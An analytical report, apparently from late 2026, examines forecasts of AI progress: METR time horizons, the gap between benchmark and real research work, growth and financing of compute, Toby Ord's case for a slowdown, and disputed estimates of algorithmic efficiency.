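*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' spending on compute. By November 2026 growth had not slowed. METR had added much longer tasks, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time was about 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year.

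That is also no faster than the 89 days in the January table. If doubling times had kept shrinking through 2026, the new figure should have been lower. The comparison is rough, because METR changed the tasks in between.

### What the horizon leaves out

METR needed the new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the models. Its central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, but the newsletter Understanding AI notes that the plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is almost four doublings above the bottom, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. The newsletter concluded that, with so few long tasks, nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artifact.

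Longer tasks reduce this uncertainty, but they don't make the tests resemble ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences: a computer scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and few mistakes have serious consequences. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

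A week of work on METR's tasks is not equivalent to a week of work in an office. But every model in the series was tested on tasks with the same limitations, so those limitations distort the level of the time horizon more than its growth. This difference would undermine the trend only if newer models had improved mostly on tidy tasks and much less on untidy ones.

The November results suggest that this has happened to some extent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's tests of public models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential trend continued on tasks where a computer could check the result. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff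 found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests show that the models' judgment lags behind their coding, but one round of tests cannot show how quickly their judgment is improving.

The choice of a 50% success rate also makes the models look more capable than a stricter threshold would. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls it a low bar and notes the lack of data at 95% or 99%. METR's formula allows a rough estimate. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and Naam gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. If the first figure is exactly 16, *β* equals 1 and the odds of success are the horizon divided by the length of the task. The model would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about 1.8 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. Few tasks test the formula at such high success rates,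 so the last figure is little more than an illustration. *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, a forum post about METR's original study, similarly argued that requiring high reliability would shrink a one-hour horizon more than tenfold.

If *β* stays the same from one model to the next, the 50%, 80% and 99% horizons all double at the same rate, and someone who needs 99% reliability sees the same exponential growth several years later. If *β* falls, the horizons for higher reliability grow more slowly than the headline figure.

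### The case for a slowdown in 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* appeared in February 2026 and used METR's earlier data on 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025. Its logistic curve, steepest on 6 June 2025, matched the measured horizons much better than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340.

This comparison depends on the choice of scale, as does the disagreement between the index and the horizon. The paper measured errors in time, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of time. A 20% miss is an error of 0.6 minutes on a three-minute horizon and 30 minutes on a 150-minute horizon, and squaring the errors makes the second count 2,500 times as much. The paper's score therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, whereas on METR's scale the two misses count equally. The logistic curve also has an extra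 parameter, and the paper scored both curves on the same data it used to fit them. The paper acknowledges these problems and calls its curve a plausible alternative, not a forecast.

The logistic curve still implied a prediction, because a logistic curve's ceiling is always twice its height at the steepest point. This curve was steepest two months before GPT-5 came out. Even if it passed near the 214 minutes that METR later gave GPT-5, its ceiling would be no more than about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 probably exceeded that within days of the paper's publication, although the low end of its range did not. Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours were more than double the ceiling, and GPT-6 Astra's figure of a working week is more than five times as high as the ceiling.

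The paper's second model is harder to test. It treats capability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and reasoning, each of which follows its own logistic curve. In the fitted version, the basic language model's curve was steepest in November 2024, and reasoning's was due to be steepest on 6 June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off.

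When the effects of several such technologies multiply, their growth rates add. In the paper's simplest case, *k* technologies start far below their ceilings and each contributes 1 to the growth rate, so the total starts at *k*. Each contribution fades to zero as the technology matures, so the total can only fall unless a new technology adds to it. On this view, reasoning sped up progress in 2024, and keeping up that pace would require another breakthrough of similar size before reasoning matured.

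GPT-6 Astra was released two months after the two forecasts were due to diverge. METR's original exponential trend, which doubled every seven months, would have taken GPT-5's time horizon from 214 minutes to about 13 hours by September 2026. Astra's horizon is roughly 40 hours, three times that, so growth was faster than even the exponential trend that the paper disputed. The new task suite may account for some of the difference, but it would have to inflate Astra's horizon severalfold for the plateau forecast to be correct.

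A defender of the second model could reply that a third technology arrived in 2026. This would be consistent with the paper, which predicts a plateau only if breakthroughs stop. But unless someone specifies beforehand what counts as a breakthrough, any continued growth can be attributed to one, and the model no longer predicts when growth will end.

### Benchmark hours and working hours

AI companies have started to publish how often their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer) succeed at work their own researchers give them. Naam used these figures in November 2026 to argue that benchmarks and the forecasts built on them greatly overstate what AI can do. He found that agents could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. The benchmark trend implied task lengths 41 and 33 times as long. *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario in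 which AI rapidly automates its own development, predicted task lengths more than 100 times too high.

OpenAI published its first figures in September 2026, in *Research acceleration*. The company grouped tasks that researchers gave to agents by how long a person would have taken, and an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. In November, the follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reported how often agents finished tasks on their own.

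METR's formula can convert those success rates into horizons. The lower two rows of this table are calculated as if every task had its group's middle length on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for the first group and 5.7 hours for the second.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
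| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure for 80% success agrees with Naam's, although he adjusted his upward for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. The 50% horizon of 2.2 hours is about an eighteenth of the working week estimated for GPT-6 Astra from METR's tasks. OpenAI's own numbers therefore support Naam's main point that benchmark horizons are many times longer than those on real research work.

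The size of the gap is less certain. Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations from the ECI, and for OpenAI they come to almost nine hours at 80% success. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is Claude Mythos Preview's four hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. He also notes that METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and that a specialist might work up to ten times as fast. An OpenAI researcher who knows the code may need an hour for a task that would take METR's testers most of a day. This difference in human speed could account for much of the gap, even if the agents are equally capable.

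OpenAI's averages also combine very different kinds of work. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If researchers split their requests evenly between monitoring and model-serving tasks, the average would be 52%. If three quarters of the requests were for model-serving tasks, the same agents would average 39%. The iXBT article notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved. The averages would understate progress if researchers began delegating harder tasks, and overstate it if they learned to choose tasks that agents do well.

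Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, but whether it is depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. In OpenAI's figures, the implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is only somewhat slower than on METR's tasks. The implied 80% horizon grew by less than a third. The same measured success rates produce both results because *β* fell from about 1 to about 0.7, as agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail but barely more reliable on short ones.

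The 80% figures are fragile because they come from extending a line through two points to much shorter tasks. If agents had succeeded at 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, and most of the contrast would disappear. Naam, working from OpenAI's monthly data, also found much slower growth at 80% than the forecasts implied, which makes the contrast more credible. Google has published figures for only one period, which is not enough to show a trend.

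If the 80% horizon on real work doubled every four months from now on, it would close a 33-fold gap to today's benchmark level in about 20 months. At the pace that OpenAI's figures imply for March to October 2026, closing the gap would take about eight years.

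## Why computing power has multiplied, and what could slow it

At the end of 2023, OpenAI had computing power equal to an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip. Two years later it had the equivalent of 1.7 million, which means its computing power roughly quadrupled each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates both chip figures from the electrical capacity of the data centres OpenAI rents, which rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts.

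Developers use most of their chips for experiments and for serving customers, so the compute used to train a single model can grow faster or slower than their total compute. Training compute is the product of four factors: the developer's yearly spending on compute, the number of operations (FLOP) a dollar buys, the share of its chips used for the training run, and the length of the run in years. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year, each dollar buys 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and a run uses 40% of the chips for a quarter of a year. The run then takes 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>18</sup> × 0.4 × 0.25, or 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

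| Factor | Growth in a year | Date of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | 3-fold at OpenAI, 4-fold at Anthropic | 2026 |
| Operations per dollar | about 1.3-fold | long-run average |
| Length of training runs | about 1.3-fold | decade to about 2024 |
| Share of chips in one run | no reliable trend | a single figure, for 2024 |

The spending figures appear in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its research from November 2026. If the share of chips stays the same, multiplying the other three factors gives about fivefold growth a year for OpenAI and nearly sevenfold for Anthropic.

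These products are probably too high for 2026, because chips have become more expensive to rent. The writer Benjamin Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of compute used to fall by about 30% a year but rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. If prices ended the year 30% higher, a dollar would rent about a quarter less compute than the year before, and the products would drop to about threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic.

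A different estimate starts from the cost of individual runs. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) covers the largest models, and its doubling time equals 2.8-fold growth in cost a year. The cost of a run already reflects its length and its share of the chips, so the only other factor is the yearly improvement in operations per dollar. Multiplying by that improvement, 1.3-fold, gives about 3.7-fold growth in training compute a year.

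### Two factors with hard limits

The share of a developer's chips used for a single run can't rise past 100%. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of the compute OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024, while the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Raising that share to 40% would make a run four times as large, which is about the same gain as one year of recent growth. But a developer can do this only once, and it would have to give up a third of its other research computing.

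The share can also fall, as it probably did with GPT-5. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. GPT-4.5 was unusually large, and most of its compute went into pre-training, where a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, which had produced the first reasoning models, still used a small part of training compute, so adding compute there brought larger gains. OpenAI could therefore get a better model by doing more reinforcement learning on a smaller base model, which was also cheaper to run. The compute used to train its flagship model probably fell in a year when the company's total compute roughly quadrupled. Capability can rise for a while without larger training runs, although Epoch AI expected the next generation to need more compute again.

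The useful length of a run is limited too, because a developer largely commits to particular chips and methods at the start. Starting earlier gives the run more time but worse technology. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g*, a run of length *L* that must finish on a fixed date gets effective compute proportional to *L*e<sup>−*gL*</sup>, which is highest when *L* = 1/*g*. If operations per dollar grow 1.3-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, a common estimate, then *g* is ln 3.9, or about 1.36, and the best length is about nine months. Large runs took up to about 90 days in 2024. If they kept lengthening by 30% a year, they would reach nine months around 2028, and this source of growth would then run out.

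In the long run, growth in training compute has to come from more spending and better chips. On recent figures, spending contributes far more, tripling or quadrupling each year, while the computing power a dollar buys takes over two and a half years to double.

### How fast the totals are growing

The best-known estimate, that training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year, is one of the least current. Epoch AI says it has limited data on leading companies' unreleased training details after early 2025, and GPT-5 shows that the trend may have changed since then. Figures for chips are newer because chipmakers report their sales.

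| Quantity | Growth in a year | Data up to |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading models | 4- to 5-fold | early 2025 |
| Computing cost of the largest runs | 2.8-fold | 2024 |
| OpenAI's total compute | 4-fold | end of 2025 |
| World stock of AI chips, by computing power | 3-fold | end of 2025 |
| AI chips sold per quarter, by computing power | 2.5-fold | 2026 |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's analysis of 29 October 2026, which found that the computing power of new chips doubles every nine months, after a surge in 2023. An earlier estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues used, put the doubling time for global capacity at seven months. Growth in chip capacity therefore appears to have slowed somewhat, though part of the difference may come from changes in what Epoch AI measured.

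The largest clusters of chips grow in jumps. At the end of 2025, Amazon's campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, held chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI, xAI planned to expand its Colossus 2 site in Memphis to about 1.4 million in 2026, nearly three times as many. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of Epoch AI's posts, includes a forecast that no data centre will be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Epoch AI expects the largest sites to catch up with the trend in late 2027 or early 2028, when several bigger ones open. Total capacity can keep growing meanwhile if companies build more sites at once.

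### From capability to revenue to chips

Most of the growth in compute comes from developers spending more on it, like the saver who can deposit more each year because their salary keeps rising. Part of that extra money comes from AI itself, because better AI earns more revenue, which developers spend on chips.

Revenue in this loop has grown very fast. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The acceleration came from Anthropic. Epoch AI found that after each company passed $1 billion in annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve), Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year and OpenAI's grew 3.4-fold. Anthropic's annualised revenue then rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion by May 2026.

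Anthropic's growth overstates the strength of the loop for the industry, because some of its new customers would otherwise have paid OpenAI. Revenue that moves from one company to another lets the company that gains it buy more chips, but does not increase the industry's total revenue. Todd expected that once Anthropic had caught up, its growth might slow to the rate of the industry.

Computing power also limits revenue. Todd thought Anthropic could not sustain its growth in the first quarter of 2026, equivalent to 81-fold a year, because there were too few chips to serve so many customers. When chips are scarce, more revenue pushes up their price until factories and data centres catch up. The 30% rise in rental prices, for example, meant that companies' extra revenue bought fewer additional chips than it would have at steady prices.

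### How much investors still pay for

In 2025, investors covered over half of Anthropic's costs. Epoch AI cites an optimistic projection the company made that December, of a $5.2 billion loss before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. That implies costs of $9.7 billion on the same basis, of which customers paid 46%.

Epoch AI estimates that by the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. Its revenue, at the previous May's rate, would have covered that spending, though not necessarily its other costs. Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its spending on compute, so it has become less dependent on investors to pay for its current chips.

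Anthropic still relies on investors to finance its future computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since committed nearly $50 billion of debt to the programme, about $34.5 billion for Google's AI chips (TPUs) and $15.2 billion for five data centres. Separate companies borrow the money, own the equipment, and repay the lenders with rent from Anthropic's use of it. The lenders are betting that Anthropic's revenue will soon grow enough to cover that rent.

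Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI developers' budgets depend largely on what investors expect, and less on current revenue. Companies can therefore buy chips before they have earned the money for them, which makes the loop faster than one funded by profits. But if investors lost confidence, compute growth could slow even while AI kept improving.

### Ten percent of the world economy

The largest buyers of chips are established companies that pay for them mostly with income from their other businesses. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reports that the four companies planned to increase their capital spending by 77% that year. Not all of this spending goes to AI, but the figure is a useful starting point for asking how long such growth could last.

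World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. If it grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, and the four companies keep raising their spending by 77%, the figures would be as follows.

| Year | Capital spending | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 1.0% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 1.7% |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 2.9% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 4.9% |
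| 2031 | $12.6 trillion | 8.2% |
| 2032 | $22.3 trillion | 13.9% |

Spending would reach 10% of world output after about 5.4 years, around the end of 2031. The starting level has little effect on this date. If only half of the $725 billion went to AI, AI spending would reach 10% about 16 months later.

The world invests roughly a quarter of its output in everything from housing to railways, so AI data centres would by then take about 40% of all investment. That is conceivable only if AI makes the economy grow much faster, or if people consume much less. Growth of 77% a year could therefore continue for several more years in the current economy, but not much longer.

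Leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world total for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, the two companies start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. If the world total grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's later figure for chip sales, they reach 80% in three years. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the chip industry. By Epoch AI's estimate, continuing to quadruple their compute would then require the world to more than double AI capital spending every year, even with better chips.

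### Power, memory, money and neighbours

Electricity is the most obvious of several things that could slow the growth of compute before spending on it reaches any given share of the world economy. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI forecasts internally that its data-centre capacity will be in the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year from 2025. At the same rate, it would reach about 188 gigawatts by the end of 2030. The Information cites a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that total demand for data centres could reach 156 gigawatts by then.

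An AI company also needs sites where it can use the electricity. Epoch AI points out that large power connections, permits and equipment are hard to get, which is why Anthropic's five data centres involve several developers in different power markets. The developers can build in parallel, so a delay at one site does not hold up the others.

High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy, accounted for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components in May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A doubling of the memory price alone would raise the total component cost by 63%. So far, a squeeze on memory has not stopped companies from running more AI agents. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run them, measured by an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw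 computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

People disagree more about whether capital is a bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs about $38 billion up front, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the cost as high as $50 billion. The Information, introducing a panel with executives from three companies that rent out AI chips, calls capital the primary bottleneck, ahead of compute. Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's success in raising debt that capital is not the primary bottleneck in the near term.

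That success depended on suppliers. Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent only $4.5 billion, or 13%, without that protection, and charged 8.5% interest on it, compared with 5.75% on most of the rest. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same approach for more than 20 gigawatts of chips by 2028. If each gigawatt needed as much debt as the first, the total would be nearly $700 billion, and suppliers would have to guarantee about $600 billion of it to keep the same proportion. It is far from clear that any supplier could credibly promise that much. Anthropic's case is therefore good evidence that money was available for the 2026 build-out, but weak evidence that it will be available for one twenty times as large.

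The established companies are also running short of spare cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to expand further. Lenders may be willing to provide the money, but the companies could no longer increase spending faster than profits just by redirecting cash from operations.

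Local opposition has had a smaller effect so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that residents' resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and of projects worth $85 billion over three years. The $85 billion is about 12% of what the four large companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. Developers can move a cancelled project elsewhere, but this becomes harder if opposition spreads to places with spare electricity.

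### Ord's case for a slowdown from 2027

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues that progress could slow even if compute keeps growing, because each further increase brings less improvement. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that each halving of a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a millionfold increase takes about nine years.

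This relationship alone is a poor guide to useful abilities. The error measures how well a model predicts text, and small reductions in it have accompanied large gains in what models can do. Ord has a more specific argument about reinforcement learning, which is why he expects noticeable slowing from 2027 but not much in 2026.

When developers began scaling up reinforcement learning, it used so little compute that they could multiply it cheaply. Suppose pre-training costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 1. Raising spending on reinforcement learning to 10 adds only 9% to the total cost, and raising it from 10 to 100 adds 82%. The next tenfold increase, to 1,000, makes the whole run 5.5 times as expensive. Ord thinks developers enjoyed a burst of cheap progress that ends when reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training. He leaves open whether they will find something new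 to scale.

Ord also argues that reinforcement learning makes poor use of compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises his calculation, which uses charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. On a mathematics competition, 100 times as much compute for answering each question raised the model's score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord infers that reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times as much compute to match the first gain. He adds that reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to make use of longer answers, so customers pay more every time they use the model.

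Epoch AI accepts much of this but considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin. The charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and better methods can change the slope. A newer method more than doubled the slope in one study at a much smaller scale. Epoch AI also argues that the cost of using a model soon falls. The price of reaching a given level of capability fell roughly five- to tenfold a year, so a task that cost $50,000 at first might cost $500 two years later. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI had fallen 13-fold in a year.

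Falling prices are a good reason to doubt that advanced AI will remain expensive, but they don't answer Ord's main point, which is about what it takes to reach next year's abilities. They show that developers can cheaply reproduce abilities that already exist. Time horizons kept growing in 2026, but that doesn't refute Ord either, because he expected the slowdown to come later.

### If spending only keeps pace with the economy

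If spending on AI chips stopped growing, the world's stock of computing power would keep growing, because companies would add new chips to the ones they have and a dollar would buy more computing power each year. Suppose the amount of computing power bought each year had been growing 2.5-fold, and flat spending then bought 30% more each year. Ignoring chips that wear out, the stock would grow by 78% in the first year, 57% in the second and 47% in the third. The growth rate would continue to fall towards 30%, even though each year would add more computing power than the year before.

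*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which slower compute growth slows algorithmic progress and capability growth in proportion. Capability is measured by the time horizon *Y*, which depends on effective compute, *AC*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *C* is training compute. Efficiency improves at a rate proportional to *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>*E*<sup>*λ*</sup>, where *E* is the compute that developers use for experiments. A positive *β* means that improvements become harder to find as *A* rises, and *λ* is how strongly extra experiment compute speeds them up.

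Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to *E*<sup>*λ*</sup>/*A*<sup>*β*</sup>. That rate can stay constant only if the numerator and denominator grow equally fast, so efficiency has to grow *λ*/*β* times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together at a continuous rate *g*, the horizon grows at *γ*(1 + *λ*/*β*)*g*, where *γ* is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more effective compute. Halving *g*, for example by slowing compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year, doubles the horizon's doubling time.

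This result requires *γ* to stay constant. To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Training methods barely differ within each family. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and the researchers do not treat two families as decisive evidence.

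They then applied the model to OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which imply a slowdown from about 2028. Under those projections, the model predicts a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the doublings needed to reach them fall in the slow period. If a horizon doubles every seven months for the first four doublings and every 14 months after that, a milestone six doublings away arrives 14 months late, and one ten doublings away arrives 42 months late.

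These dates are already outdated because the forecast starts from the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week, roughly two doublings short of a working month. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, models would reach a working month around April 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. They would reach a working year in the spring of 2028, so the slowdown would mostly affect later milestones.

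The recent speedup also counts against strict proportionality. The horizon's doubling time fell by almost half after 2024, while OpenAI's compute kept growing about fourfold a year. Something other than the amount of compute must have changed, and the obvious candidate is the move to reasoning models. Compute may still be important, but the horizon can grow faster without faster compute growth, and presumably slower without slower compute growth.

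The forecast depends most on the assumption that experiments need ever more compute and that extra research labour, whether human or AI, cannot replace it. That assumption rules out the possibility that AI systems speed up progress through better research alone. If spending on compute grew by only 3% a year, like the world economy, compute would grow 1.34-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the horizon's doubling time would then eventually rise from 3.6 months to about 18 months. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year despite the slower growth in compute, the doubling time would rise to less than seven months.

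## Whether algorithmic improvements multiply

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in a 2024 paper that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Researchers have since disputed both the size of the figure and what it measures. Part of the gain may be a by-product of growing compute, and that part would stop if compute stopped growing.

### Two ways to estimate efficiency

The direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of capability and track the least training compute anyone has needed to reach it. This requires models with similar scores and known training compute, but few companies publish how much compute they use. With so few models to compare, one unusual pair can produce an absurd result. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. As Ho notes in an essay for Epoch AI,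 a fivefold gain every month would multiply to 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million, over a year.

The other way is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems that predicts capability from training compute and release date. Suppose ten times as much compute adds 10 points to a score, while a year of better methods adds 5. On a logarithmic scale, a year of better methods then equals half of a tenfold increase in compute, so efficiency grows by a factor of 10<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 3.2, per year.

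Ho and colleagues used such a model in 2024 and assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this assumption can bias the estimate in either direction. In the example above, the developers with the best methods might also train the largest models, so part of the 10 points would come from their methods. If compute alone adds only 5 points, a year of progress equals a tenfold increase in compute. But the data may include small models only when their developers had unusually good methods, which would make compute look less useful than it is. If compute really adds 20 points, a year of progress equals only a 1.8-fold increase. Ho accepts that efficiency might be growing as much as nine times more slowly than his paper estimated.

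### Why the estimates range from 3 to 60

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) gives the highest widely circulated estimate. It draws a line through the models that used the least training compute for their capability. The table compares this estimate with three others.

| Estimate | Growth in efficiency per year | What it covers |
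|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold (95% interval 1.5 to 64) | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3-fold (95% interval 2 to 40) | Mostly pre-training |
| Ho's own guess, February 2026 | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) | All training |
| MIRI, December 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | Catching up with existing capabilities, 2023 to 2025, all training |

Over three years, threefold annual growth makes training 27 times as efficient, tenfold growth 1,000 times and sixtyfold growth 216,000 times. Some of this disagreement comes from differences in method. In a 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues estimated the growth rate in three different ways and got sixfold, tenfold and twentyfold.

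Much of the rest comes from the estimates counting different things. The 2024 estimate leaves out post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers use reinforcement learning and other methods to make it more useful. Post-training produced reasoning models. Epoch AI's research page *AI software progress* summarises an analysis in which reasoning models were as big an improvement, at least on some benchmarks, as the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. The analysis put the gain at roughly tenfold. An estimate that covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training therefore counts a gain that an estimate ending in 2023 misses.

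Catching up is also easier than moving the frontier, partly because of distillation, in which a new model learns from a larger one. Researchers usually count only the new model's training compute and leave out the larger model's. By that count, DistilBERT, an early example, was a gain of more than thirtyfold, since it kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. MIRI's estimate is therefore useful for judging how soon a smaller company could copy today's best model, but it exaggerates how much better next year's best model will be.

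Ho finds even his own guess of tenfold growth a year hard to reconcile with how AI models have changed. At that rate, training would have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. Yet the two designs are not very different. He suspects that better data and scale-dependent improvements explain much of the discrepancy.

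### Multiplying or adding

Three improvements that each raise efficiency by half bring it to about 3.4 times its original level (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5) if they multiply. If each adds half of the original efficiency, they bring it to only 2.5 times. With ten improvements, the totals are about 58 times and 6 times. If researchers keep finding improvements of this size at a steady rate, efficiency compounds when the improvements multiply and grows linearly when they add.

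In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether improvements multiply, using small versions of the Transformer. They removed refinements made since 2017, such as a new way of encoding word order, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. The effects of removing the refinements one at a time multiply to 3.55, but with four of them removed together, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute. That is also less than the roughly 2.5 times predicted by adding the separate effects.

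They compare the result to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would probably perform worse there than it did in the original Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Someone who tested each old part this way would overestimate how much each new part contributed.

The size of the shortfall depends on how one measures it. Trend lines fitted to models of several sizes give 1.33. Individual training runs give 2.7, which is still well below 3.55 but about what one would expect if the gains added. The experiment is good evidence that the separate gains don't simply multiply, but it doesn't show how much they overlap.

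It also doesn't rule out compounding. Suppose each year's new methods let developers match the previous year's best system with a third less compute. Efficiency then grows 1.5-fold every year, however the methods interact, because each gain is measured against the latest system. The problem arises when someone multiplies gains that researchers measured separately. Those gains are often already too high. Gundlach and colleagues found that papers introducing a new method tended to report larger gains than later papers that compared several methods.

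### A saving that grows with the training run

The refinements in that experiment saved about the same share of compute in training runs of every size. The Transformer itself saved a larger share in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, an older design that processes text one word at a time.

In the first version of their paper, from November 2025, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. Between these points, the Transformer's compute rose 30-fold and its saving over the LSTM rose 4.1-fold. If the saving follows a power law, it is proportional to compute raised to the power log 4.1 / log 30, or 0.42. At 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which is 10<sup>8</sup> times the compute of the smaller Transformer, the saving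 would then be 6.3 × (10<sup>8</sup>)<sup>0.42</sup>, or roughly 14,000-fold.

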